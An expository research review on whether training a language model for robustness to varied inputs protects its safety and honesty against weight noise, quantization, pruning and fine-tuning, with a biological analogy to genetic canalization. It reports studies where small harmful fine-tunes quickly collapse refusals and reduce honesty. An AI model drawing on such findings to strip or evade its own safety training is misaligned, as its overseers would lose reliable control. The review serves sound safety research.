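# Does robustness to varied inputs carry over to robustness against weight changes and fine-tuning?

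## Changed inputs, changed weights and the question of carry-over

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps behaving as it did when something around it or inside it changes. Much of the research tests robustness by changing the inputs, such as with new topics, odd phrasings or users who push for a bad answer. Other research changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. In practice, people routinely change weights when they compress a model to fit a smaller machine or train it further for a job its makers never planned for. Whether robustness to changed inputs brings robustness to changed weights is an open question, and biologists have long debated a closely related one.

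If a company trains a model to be honest in many different settings, does that variety protect the honesty when an outsider later trains the model on something else? *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a similar experiment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Five percent of the training data were invented conversations from twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, with scores for fifteen traits, including truthfulness. In one conversation, a user asks whether a clinical trial the model cited earlier is real, and the model scores well for retracting the claim.

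The team then trained the model to give bad medical advice, as the stranger might. On a test of general misbehavior outside medicine, its score fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of a model that had not gone through the reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. On HealthBench, a medical test close to what the harmful training aimed at, the scores fell by 0.31 and 0.35 respectively, so the earlier training helped very little there. The earlier training seems to have protected the model, at least outside the area the harmful training targeted, but it is much harder to say whether the variety of that earlier training was the reason.

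### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the model combines those numbers with its weights (often several billion of them), and a probability for each possible next piece of text comes out. Write θ for all the weights together and x for an input. The loss, L(θ; x), is a single number for how far the model's output on x lies from the output that the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

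$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x)$$

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times over many examples.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new and usually far fewer examples. LoRA, a popular version that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which can change each weight matrix only along a limited number of directions. In both versions, the loss depends only on the new examples unless someone adds a term for the old behavior. Without such a term, an old behavior such as honesty persists if the new examples happen to reinforce it or if the weight updates happen not to affect it.

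### Two averages

Input robustness is how far behavior stays the same when the inputs change and the weights do not. Weight robustness is how far it stays the same when noise, pruning or quantization changes the weights and the inputs stay put. If L measures failures of the behavior in question, say dishonest answers, each robustness comes down to an average rise in loss:

$$\text{input gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L(\theta; x')\big] - L(\theta; x)$$

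$$\text{weight gap} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(\theta + \rho v; x)\big] - L(\theta; x)$$

The symbol E stands for an average, taken over changed versions x′ of the input in the input gap and over random directions v in the weight gap, where ρ sets the size of the disturbance. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight gap in this form to study how robust a model's refusals of harmful requests are. A small gap means the model is robust, but not that its behavior was good to begin with, since a model that always lies, under any disturbance, has a gap of zero.

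Average robustness also differs from worst-case robustness. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average robustness as the probability that a classifier gives the same answer when noise is added to its input. Under the more familiar notion of adversarial robustness, a classifier is robust only if that probability is one. A classifier that gives the right answer on 999 of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture therefore has high average robustness but is not adversarially robust.

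Training against the worst case is harder for weights than for inputs. In adversarial training, an imagined opponent alters the inputs to cause the most error while the trainer adjusts the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out that when the opponent alters the weights instead, the opponent and the trainer are both changing the same numbers.

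### From random noise to harmful training

Weight changes differ in how directed they are, meaning how far they are chosen for their effect on behavior. Random noise is the least directed. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, comes next because it rounds weights by a rule, but the rule isn't designed to produce new behavior. Pruning requires a choice of which weights to remove. Harmless fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new goal unrelated to the old behavior, and harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of a goal opposed to it.

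The best direct evidence for this ordering comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They moved models' weights the same distance in differently chosen directions and retested the models. In nearly all random directions, performance stayed flat up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99 percent confidence that noise of a set size left safety scores intact in over 90 percent of directions. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, every ability was gone at the smallest distance they tried.

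The fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction of the developer's later update to Qwen behaved much like a random one. The direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, did damage sooner. Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics and coding ability held up. These are three fine-tunes of one model, so the ordering is best treated as a rule of thumb.

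Part of the reason is the number of weights. In a model with eight billion of them, a random step typically has about one ninety-thousandth of its length along any single direction fixed in advance. A gradient step on a new goal lies entirely along the direction in which that goal's loss falls fastest. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) finds that fine-tuning updates are far more concentrated in a few strong directions than random noise is. However, training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update of all, so the concentration is a feature of gradient training in general and doesn't indicate what the training was for.

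The damage from a weight change depends on its size as well as on how directed it is. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, to label simple statements true or false. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97 percent with 16-bit weights and 95 or 97 percent with 4-bit weights, depending on the method. One 2-bit method lowered its score to 68 percent, and its score on statements containing "not" fell from 93 to 49 percent. The 4-bit models still gave false answers when a prompt told them to lie, so their tolerance of rounding did not extend to hostile inputs.

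Rounding a model's weights also has different effects from adding noise. Liu and colleagues tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their lightest noise hurt the model's prediction of ordinary text more than 4-bit rounding did, but it raised compliance with harmful requests less, from 10.7 to 14.7 percent, compared with 21.0 percent for the 4-bit version. Two other ways of scoring the answers showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that many quantization methods choose their rounding to protect performance on ordinary text, but not to preserve refusals.

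Pruning usually involves a similar choice. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it on sample texts, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Removing half the weights this way made it harder for a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal signals whether a statement was true. This result doesn't show how pruning affects what the model asserts. In a comparison across six models, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that harm from quantization builds up smoothly, whereas harm from pruning shows thresholds.

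With harmless fine-tuning the change acquires a goal, and from here on the relevant property is resistance to fine-tuning: how far a trained behavior survives later training. The word "harmless" describes the data and promises nothing about the effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer sets with the safety-related questions taken out. Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every case. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, the harm was far smaller, which points to the content of the new data and away from the mere act of fine-tuning. (A model's own answers already have a low loss, so the steps were probably shorter as well as differently aimed. The experiment does not separate the two.)

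Training on well-behaved examples can still do harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, yet misbehavior on a gender-equality test rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent because the models carried a habit into a setting where it was wrong. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless training can also erase a trained behavior while general ability stays intact, a loss usually called wash-out.

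A small amount of harmful data can make a model less honest, even if the data has nothing to do with honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. On one part of the test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. On another part, the incorrect mathematics raised the honesty score, but in most comparisons the harmful data lowered it. When bad medical answers made up 1 percent of an otherwise ordinary training set, the honesty score fell by 25 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 percent for Llama.

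### The parallel with mutation

Biologists define robustness in nearly the same terms. In *Robustness and evolution*, Félix and Wagner (2008) define it as the persistence of a trait under perturbation, and they insist that the word has no clear meaning until the trait and the perturbation are specified. A trait is environmentally robust if it stays constant when the organism's surroundings change, and genetically robust if it stays constant under mutation. The surroundings correspond to a model's inputs, the genes to its weights, and the traits to its behavior.

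Their example is the vulva of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which forms when three of a row of six cells take on particular roles. Among genetically identical worms in standard conditions, the pattern goes wrong in at most about one in a thousand animals.

There is good reason to expect the two kinds of biological robustness to go together. Heat might make a protein break down faster, for example, and a mutation might make the cell produce less of it. Either way, the organism has too little of the protein, and whatever compensates for one shortage should compensate for the other. According to the congruence hypothesis, genetic robustness evolved as a by-product of selection for environmental robustness. But Félix and Wagner also note that a given environmental change and a given mutation may affect quite different parts of the system, and in 2008 they knew of no systematic experimental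 test.

The parallel is limited mainly because mutation is undirected, whereas fine-tuning selects changes that serve a new goal. Biologists can study mutation almost by itself by breeding each generation from one or two individuals picked at random, so that natural selection has little chance to remove the damage. After 400 generations of this, errors in the vulva pattern had increased in most of the worm lines. That procedure is close to adding noise to a model's weights. Breeding for a new trait would be closer to fine-tuning, and robustness does seem to slow the response to such breeding at first, because a robust trait varies little and selection needs variation to act on. But a breeder still has to wait for useful mutations to appear, while a gradient gives the useful direction at once. Biological evidence therefore bears mostly on noise and rounding, and only weakly on fine-tuning.

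### Correlation, cause and mechanism

"Input robustness carries over to the weights" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Carry-over can mean that models that hold up better under changed inputs also hold up better under changed weights. To test this, researchers need to measure both kinds of robustness, for the same behavior, in many models. A correlation of this sort is fairly easy to find but also easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues found that tolerance of random noise grows with model size. Larger models probably also cope better with unfamiliar inputs, so a mix of large and small models could show a strong correlation even if neither kind of robustness contributed to the other. Comparing models of equal size would rule out size as the explanation.

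The stronger, causal claim is that varying only the inputs during training improves weight robustness or resistance to fine-tuning. This is the strict meaning of "carry-over". Testing it requires an experiment in which two models start from the same weights and train for equally long with the same scoring, one on a wide range of situations and the other on a narrow range. They should behave about equally well at the end of training and then undergo identical weight changes. The experiment needs repeating with different random seeds because chance differences are large. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five seeds, and in one case the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

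The OpenAI experiment falls short of this standard, as its authors acknowledge. Their comparison model had skipped reinforcement learning, so the result is equally consistent with long reinforcement learning of any kind making behavior harder to dislodge. In a useful control, they scored the same conversations for generic helpfulness and found no significant improvement on ten alignment and health tests, so the scoring evidently mattered. But that control measured how the models behaved at the end of reinforcement learning, not what survived a later attack. There is also some reason to doubt that variety was responsible. When Jagadeesh and colleagues drew all the trait conversations from health, the model still beat its baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

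The remaining claim is that both kinds of robustness rest on the same mechanism. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) analyzes one possible mechanism in a four-layer network. Errors from the input and errors from an early layer's weights both pass through the later layers, and both grow with the size of those layers' weight matrices, so smaller matrices would reduce both. To establish a shared mechanism in real models, researchers would have to change the suspected property directly and show that both kinds of robustness change as a result.

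Even then, carry-over would not be guaranteed, because training on varied inputs might improve input robustness by covering more cases without changing that property, leaving the matrices as large as before. This kind of mechanism also limits only the damage from a disturbance of a given size, such as noise or rounding. Fine-tuning can continue until the new loss is low, so the mechanism may only increase the number of steps needed by someone willing to keep training.

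## The mathematics linking input changes to weight changes

Most neural networks start by multiplying the input by a matrix of weights. Changing either the input or the weights can change the product, so a small change to one can have exactly the same effect as a small change to the other. This makes it possible to translate an input change into a weight change and compare their sizes. That translation is reliable, but for robustness to input changes to carry over to weight changes, weight changes must also translate into input changes, and this reverse translation often fails.

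### One linear layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. If the input changes by d, the layer returns

$$W(x+d) = Wx + Wd$$

If the weights change by D instead, it returns Wx + Dx. The results match whenever Dx = Wd. Many matrices satisfy that condition, and the smallest is

$$D = \frac{W d\, x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and xᵀ is x written as a row, so the column Wd times the row xᵀ is a matrix. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dx = Wd because xᵀx equals ‖x‖², which cancels the ‖x‖² that D divides by. The size of D is ‖Wd‖/‖x‖. No smaller matrix would work, because a matrix of size m can turn x into a vector of length at most m‖x‖.

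For example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let x = (3, 4) and d = (0.5, 0). The length of x is 5, so

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & 0.08 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has size 0.1. Multiplying D by x gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 in the first place and zero in the second, the same as d. The input (−4, 3) lies at right angles to x, and there D gives −0.24 + 0.24 = 0, so the layer treats that input exactly as before. On (6, 8) the effect doubles.

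The same formula holds inside a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information from earlier text into the current token (a word or piece of a word), followed by ordinary weight matrices. Extra text in the prompt changes the attention layer's output, and that change is the d in the formula. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that deleting a piece of the prompt and adding the matching D to the next weight matrix leaves the block's output unchanged. In a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships, the two calculations agreed to about 0.000001. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), derives a weight change of the same form but leaves models trained on language for later work.

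If every prompt acts as a weight change, then a model trained on many kinds of prompt has in effect trained under many weight changes, which is a reason to hope that robustness carries over. But D depends on the token as well as the prompt. Dherin and colleagues had to compute a new D for each token, and they suggest that in general no fixed weight change can represent a prompt exactly. They did find a good approximation in a one-layer transformer by fitting one D to as many as 100 inputs and testing it on new ones. Still, noise and fine-tuning apply one weight change to every token of every input, and nothing in the formula ensures that training on varied prompts covers such changes.

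### Weight robustness gives some input robustness

Suppose a network behaves well on x under every change of size m or less to its first weight matrix, W. Any input change d with ‖Wd‖ ≤ m‖x‖ gives the later layers the same numbers as one of those weight changes, so the network also behaves well under d. In the example above, a network that tolerates weight changes up to 0.1 must also tolerate input changes up to 0.5.

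The catch is the word "every". Language models tolerate most random weight changes but almost none of the worst ones. To get a guarantee out of tolerance of random noise, Chen and colleagues use a technique called randomized smoothing. They add fresh random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight before the model answers. Call the model's average score under this noise p, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone then moves the underlying weights a distance r in any direction at all, the average score is still at least

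$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. With p = 0.9, a move of length σ leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and a move of twice that length leaves only 0.24. The guarantee covers the noisy model and not the original one. It works because averaging over noise blurs any sudden drop in the score, so that no single direction can be too steep.

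Chen and colleagues then use the linear-layer argument to extend the bound to inputs. A token enters a language model as a list of zeros with a single 1, which selects one column of the first weight matrix. Swapping one token for another therefore has the same effect as overwriting one column with another, and r becomes the distance between the two columns. When several tokens change, the squared distances add up.

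Very few swaps are small enough for the bound to be useful. Chen and colleagues' examples are "hi" with and without a leading space, and certain punctuation marks. They call the analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitals. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can easily change the input far more than these swaps do. So weight robustness implies some input robustness in a language model, but the proven amount is tiny.

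The link also holds for rates of change, which is how Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, approach it. Let g be the rate at which the network's output f changes as the first layer's result changes. Then the gradient of f with respect to the weights is gxᵀ, and its gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg. Comparing their sizes gives

$$\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\, \lVert \nabla_W f \rVert$$

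Therefore, if a network's output barely changes with its first-layer weights W, it can change only mildly with its input x, provided W isn't large and x isn't small. Ma and Ying connect this to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For a network that fits its training data exactly under a squared-error loss, the total curvature of the loss equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A flat solution is therefore a smooth function of the input, at least at the training examples. They extend the result to nearby inputs by assuming that small weight changes don't make this gradient much larger.

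They also measured both gradients in many trained image classifiers, both fully connected and convolutional, and found a strong correlation. Training with large steps and small batches of examples tended to give low values of both. This is good evidence that the two kinds of sensitivity go together in ordinary networks, but the runs differed in step and batch size, not in the variety of their inputs, so it isn't evidence that robustness to varied inputs carries over to weight changes.

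### Why the converse fails

Robustness to input changes would carry over to weight changes only if a weight change did no more harm than some modest input change. Chen and colleagues make a similar claim in their introduction. They say that whenever a weight change breaks the model, some input change gives the same first-layer result and also breaks it. But they put no limit on the size of that input change, and it can be enormous.

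Take a layer that passes on the first number in its input and shrinks the second a hundredfold, and raise its second weight by 0.1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second output goes from 0.01 to 0.11. Getting the same result from the input alone would require adding 10 to its second number, a change ten times as long as the input. If the later layers malfunction whenever the second output exceeds 0.05, the network passes every test that changes the input by a length of 1 or less, because those changes can't push the output past 0.02, but a weight change of size 0.1 still makes it fail.

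Training on varied inputs might even create this situation. For example, a network can learn to behave the same however hard a user pushes by giving very little weight to the internal signal that represents pushiness. The signal is still there, so a small increase in one weight could make it affect the network's behavior again. Robustness that comes from ignoring a feature therefore offers no obvious protection against weight changes.

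A weight change may produce results that no input can. This happens in a single layer whenever the layer has more outputs than inputs. In a whole language model, steering shifts behavior by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal signals. Adding the vector at every token amounts to changing a bias, a weight that the model adds instead of multiplying. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt gives an unsteered model exactly the same internal state as a steered one.

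Part of the reason is that prompts can be listed one by one, while internal states fill a continuous space, so almost every point in the space has no prompt that produces it. The theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close and produces the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three language models, by trying to work backward from the steered state and by filling the prompt with examples of the steered behavior, and found none. That result is more persuasive than the theorem, although a better search might find one.

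Testers usually alter each input separately, and a bad input causes harm only once. A weight change also differs in that it affects every input and stays in place. To match it, a tester would need a different small change for every input, but the example shows that even one of these changes may have to be very large.

### One function, many sets of weights

So far the problem has been that a weight change may have no small equivalent among input changes. A more basic problem is that weight robustness isn't a property of a network's behavior at all. Consider a network with two positive weights:

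$$f(x) = a \cdot \max(0,\, bx), \qquad ab = 1$$

The function returns x for positive x and zero for negative x, whatever the value of b. If a and b are both 1, increasing a by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.1. If a is 0.1 and b is 10, the same increase changes the output from 1 to 2. The error at x = 1 is b times the shift in a, so it can be arbitrarily large even though the original function and its input robustness stay the same.

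This is the simplest case of a result from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They proved that in networks built from the max(0, ·) operation, almost any solution has another setting of the weights that computes exactly the same function but whose loss is as sharply curved as one chooses. In deeper networks, the rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the region in which the loss stays low, every solution is infinitely flat. They were arguing against the belief that flat solutions generalize better, but the argument applies equally to whether robustness to inputs carries over to robustness to weight changes. If two networks give the same output on every possible input, testing them on inputs cannot show which one is more fragile to weight changes.

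Measuring perturbations relative to the size of the weight removes this problem. A shift of 0.1 is small for a weight of 1 and huge for a weight of 0.1, but a 1 percent change in a moves the output by 1 percent in both versions. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines flatness this way, multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the toy network, with squared error, the curvature in a is b²x², and multiplying by a² gives x² for every choice of b. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops a measure that also stays the same when someone rescales individual neurons.

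The reply is reasonable for quantization, where common methods set the rounding step by the largest weights in a block, so that small weights get small errors. It doesn't help with plain gradient descent, where a small step changes the output in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 0.1 and 10. The second network's output therefore changes about 50 times as much for the same training example and step size, even though the two networks behaved identically beforehand. Models that no input test could tell apart can thus differ greatly in their resistance to fine-tuning.

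Even for rounding and noise, the reply doesn't cover every case. Let h be some internal signal, and suppose a network computes

$$(c+1)h - ch$$

The result is h for every c. With c = 0, a 1 percent increase in the first weight raises the output by 1 percent. With c = 1,000, the same 1 percent increase takes the first weight from 1,001 to 1,011.01, and the output becomes 11.01h. The small relative change in the weight has such a large effect because the output is a small difference between two large quantities. No rescaling of layers removes this sensitivity. A refusal could conceivably work this way, with a strong tendency to comply and a slightly stronger tendency to refuse. It would appear robust until something disturbed one of the two tendencies.

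These counterexamples are contrived, and trained networks may not resemble them. Ma and Ying's experiments suggest that ordinary training with large steps avoids the sharpest solutions. But the loss on any input is exactly the same for c = 0 and c = 1,000, so adding more kinds of input to the training data cannot make the loss favor the version that is more robust to weight changes. If varied training does lead to more robust weights, the cause must be the path that training takes or something added to the loss that depends on the weights themselves.

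### Training with noisy inputs

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens in the simplest kind of varied training, where each training input gets a little random noise. Write y for the network's outputs and s² for the variance of the noise. If the noise is small, the output on a noisy input is close to the original output plus the noise times the slope of the function. The noise averages to zero, so the term with the plain slope drops out of the average error. The squared slope remains. A further term, involving curvature, vanishes at the best fit because the network's output there equals the average target. What the noise adds to the average error is, for training purposes,

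$$\frac{s^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k,i} \left( \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

Small input noise therefore acts as a penalty on steep responses to the input. This penalty makes the model more robust to input changes but may do little for robustness to weight changes. In a single linear layer with weights W and input x, a weight change D shifts the output by Dx regardless of W, so training W with noisy inputs gives no protection against weight noise of a fixed size.

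With two layers there is more to gain. For positive inputs the network a·max(0, bx) has slope ab, so Bishop's penalty depends only on the product of the weights and is the same for the sturdy and fragile versions. The penalty can lower the product, though the fit gets somewhat worse. Sensitivity to weight changes depends on a² + b², which is never less than 2ab, so a lower product makes a sturdier network possible. But something else has to bring a and b close together, such as weight decay, a standard extra penalty on large weights. In this toy network input noise and weight decay together should produce some carry-over, but input noise alone would produce almost none if the weights started at 0.1 and 10.

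Bishop also calculated that the noise shifts the trained weights by an amount proportional to s², so weak noise generally leaves a network with much the same weights and flatness as ordinary training would.

All of this concerns small random noise. Bishop's expansion doesn't apply to differences in topic, such as between conversations about law and conversations about medicine. It also doesn't cover adversarial training, which uses worst-case input changes. Work there, such as *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), measures flatness directly.

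### Small changes and long fine-tuning runs

The linear-layer argument still roughly applies to a single step of fine-tuning. For one example x, the step changes the first weight matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the step size. This change has the same column-times-row form as D, and its effect on another input z is proportional to the overlap between z and x. It has no effect on an input at right angles to x, as with (−4, 3). So early in fine-tuning, an old behavior could survive simply because the inputs that trigger it overlap little with the new examples.

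After thousands of steps, the total change is a sum of many such pieces from many examples, each calculated from weights that earlier steps had already changed. Other layers have changed too, so inputs that once overlapped little may overlap more. The formulas of Bishop and of Ma and Ying describe slopes at one setting of the weights and become less accurate as the weights move away from it.

Chen and colleagues measured that distance for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Their guarantee for it holds within a radius of 0.01. Most of the distances below are measured from the same model.

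| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, small steps | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger steps | 3.14 |
| From the model to its base version | 25.98 |
| From the model to the developer's later update | 152.06 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | about 251 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled version | 358.99 |

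Every fine-tuning run, even the shortest, moves the weights beyond the guaranteed radius. Random noise can be much longer than this radius and still be harmless because very little of its length lies along any one direction, here about 0.003 out of 251. The theorem has to hold for the worst direction, so the radius it guarantees is only a few multiples of 0.003.

Chen and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to do no more harm than random noise. They describe all common fine-tuning as lying inside the basin, a region about 251 in size where random weight changes have little effect, but by their own figures the DeepSeek model is outside it. Being inside the basin also means little without knowing the direction of the weight change. The harmful fine-tuning moved the weights least, but safety collapsed fastest along its direction.

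The edge of the basin also depends on which ability is tested and how it is scored. At the noise level in the table, the model's coding score had fallen from 0.88 to 0.80, and at twice that level it was zero. When Chen and colleagues scored the model by the probabilities it gave to answers instead of by pass or fail, the basin disappeared and the loss rose smoothly. Within the basin, noise often changed the model's wording but left its refusals intact.

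Flatness should still delay the damage from fine-tuning. If the loss on the old behavior rises as ½kr², where k is the curvature along the direction of travel and r is the distance the weights move, then halving k lets the weights move about 41 percent farther before doing the same damage. This helps if the new task needs only a short move, but a longer run will exceed that distance.

In an experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained small language models (127 million weights each) from scratch and compared ordinary training with two kinds of noisy training. One added random noise to the weights, a direct way of seeking flatness (others have tried flatness-seeking methods for unlearning). The other, continuous dropout, added noise to the signals passing between layers. Those signals are the inputs to the next layer, so this method is related to training on varied inputs.

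Training with weight noise and training with dropout both made the models more robust to random weight noise. At the highest noise level, the loss on the original kind of text rose from about 3.1 to 7.41 for the ordinary model, 3.52 for the model trained with weight noise and 4.97 for the one trained with mild dropout. Under fine-tuning on computer code, the weight-noise model again did better than the ordinary one, but the mild-dropout model did worse. When fine-tuning had moved the weights by a hundredth of the length of that noise, the longest distance tested, the losses were 8.07 for ordinary training, 5.18 for weight noise and 11.72 for mild dropout, where guessing evenly among all tokens would give about 10.8. Stronger dropout lowered the dropout model's loss to 7.87, roughly level with ordinary training.

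Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that robustness to random noise translates directly into resistance to fine-tuning. The weight-noise results support it, but dropout, which adds noise to internal signals, made models more robust to random weight changes and gave little or no protection against fine-tuning. The models were small and the results apparently come from single runs, so the size of the effect may not hold up. The dropout results are still a clear case of robustness to random weight changes without much resistance to fine-tuning.

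In the theory of very wide networks, a model's weights have to move less to learn a new task as the network gets wider. Larger models also tolerate more random noise, and the basin for Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. If both trends continue, ordinary fine-tuning of large models may one day stay within the region where the small-change results apply, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current models have not reached that point. Scale would probably make the least difference for harmful fine-tuning, which already needs to move the weights very little.

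## Evolutionary theory and simulations of genetic robustness as a by-product

Fruit flies almost always have the same four bristles on one part of the back, even though they carry different gene variants and grow up in different conditions. The embryologist Conrad Waddington called this steadiness canalization, as if development ran along a canal and returned to its course after a push. In *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942), he began by observing that wild animals vary less in appearance than most mutant strains do. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he credited natural selection with making organs form normally despite slight faults in the genes or the surroundings.

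Canalization therefore covers both environmental and genetic robustness, and Waddington explained both the same way. The explanation works well for environmental robustness. If four bristles are best in all weathers, a fly that grows four in all weathers will leave more offspring. The same reasoning applies to genetic robustness, but the effect turned out to be much weaker.

### Why selection for genetic robustness is weak

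Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, modeled a trait under stabilizing selection, in which individuals near an intermediate optimum leave the most offspring. They found that selection for genetic robustness depends on how much genetic variation the population contains. A gene that hides the effects of mutations helps only individuals that carry those mutations, and stabilizing selection keeps removing them.

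A small example shows how weak the effect is. Suppose that one newborn in 10,000 has a new mutation that damages the trait, and that carriers leave 10 percent fewer offspring. Write U for the mutation rate and s for the harm. Each generation mutation adds a fraction U of carriers and selection removes a fraction s of the existing ones, so the share of carriers settles at U/s. The average loss to the population is the share of carriers times the harm:

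$$\frac{U}{s} \times s = U$$

Here carriers make up 0.001 of the population and the average loss is 0.0001. If the mutation did five times as much harm, carriers would be a fifth as common and the loss would still be 0.0001. A gene that cancelled every such mutation could therefore raise the average number of offspring by only one in 10,000. (This is for organisms with one copy of each gene. For those with two, Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, put the limit at about 2U.)

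Any loss of fitness larger than that would cancel the advantage. In a population smaller than about 1/U, here 10,000, chance would outweigh it. The advantage is usually even smaller in organisms that reproduce by cloning, because a protective gene stays in the lineage where it arose. It doesn't help healthy members of that lineage, and it helps damaged ones only by keeping them alive until a second mutation happens to repair the first. Hermisson and Wagner estimate the gain in this case at about U², or one in a hundred million with the numbers above.

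Selection can remove harmful mutations from a population, but it cannot remove uneven temperatures, so the next generation will face them too. Suppose they disturb the trait enough to reduce the average individual's offspring by 1 percent. A gene that halves the damage gains 0.5 percent, fifty times the most that a perfect defense against mutation could gain. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) reports that, in general, new mutations add only about 0.1 to 1 percent as much variation to a trait in each generation as the environment does.

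### Three explanations

If direct selection is this weak, why do so many mutations have so little effect? De Visser and colleagues sort the answers into three groups and trace them to a dispute in the 1920s and 1930s about dominance, the fact that one working copy of a gene is often enough to make up for a broken one.

Ronald Fisher thought that selection had favored genes that hide the broken copy. This explanation, called direct adaptation, is most likely to get around the limit if one mechanism protects many genes at once. If a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold, protected 1,000 genes that each suffer a harmful mutation once in 100,000 births, the benefit could approach 1 percent. De Visser and colleagues also describe a model by Krakauer and Plotkin in which small populations evolve robustness because harmful mutations build up there by chance, which makes hiding them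 more beneficial. But complex traits often depend on several independent sets of genes, which a single mechanism is unlikely to protect. When Hermisson and Wagner reviewed the experiments, they found no convincing case of genetic robustness that had evolved by direct adaptation.

J. B. S. Haldane proposed a safety margin instead. An organism makes more of an enzyme than it normally needs so that it can cope with unusual conditions, so half the amount is enough in normal conditions. This is the congruence hypothesis applied to a single gene. Meiklejohn and Hartl (2002) make the strongest general case in *A single mode of canalization*, arguing that evolution should produce one kind of buffering against all disturbances, and that most of its benefit comes from protection against the environment. That answers the puzzle about mutation rates, because the buffering can evolve for its protection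 against the environment even if protection against mutations isn't what selection favors.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that one buffer works against every kind of disturbance. De Visser and colleagues see no reason to expect this, and they point out that many defenses are quite specific. A nest protects an animal from bad weather but not from random fluctuations inside its cells. In one experiment on flies, selection made bristle numbers more even between the left and right sides of each fly without making the flies more like one another. If even two non-genetic disturbances can have separate defenses, a defense against the environment need not work against mutation.

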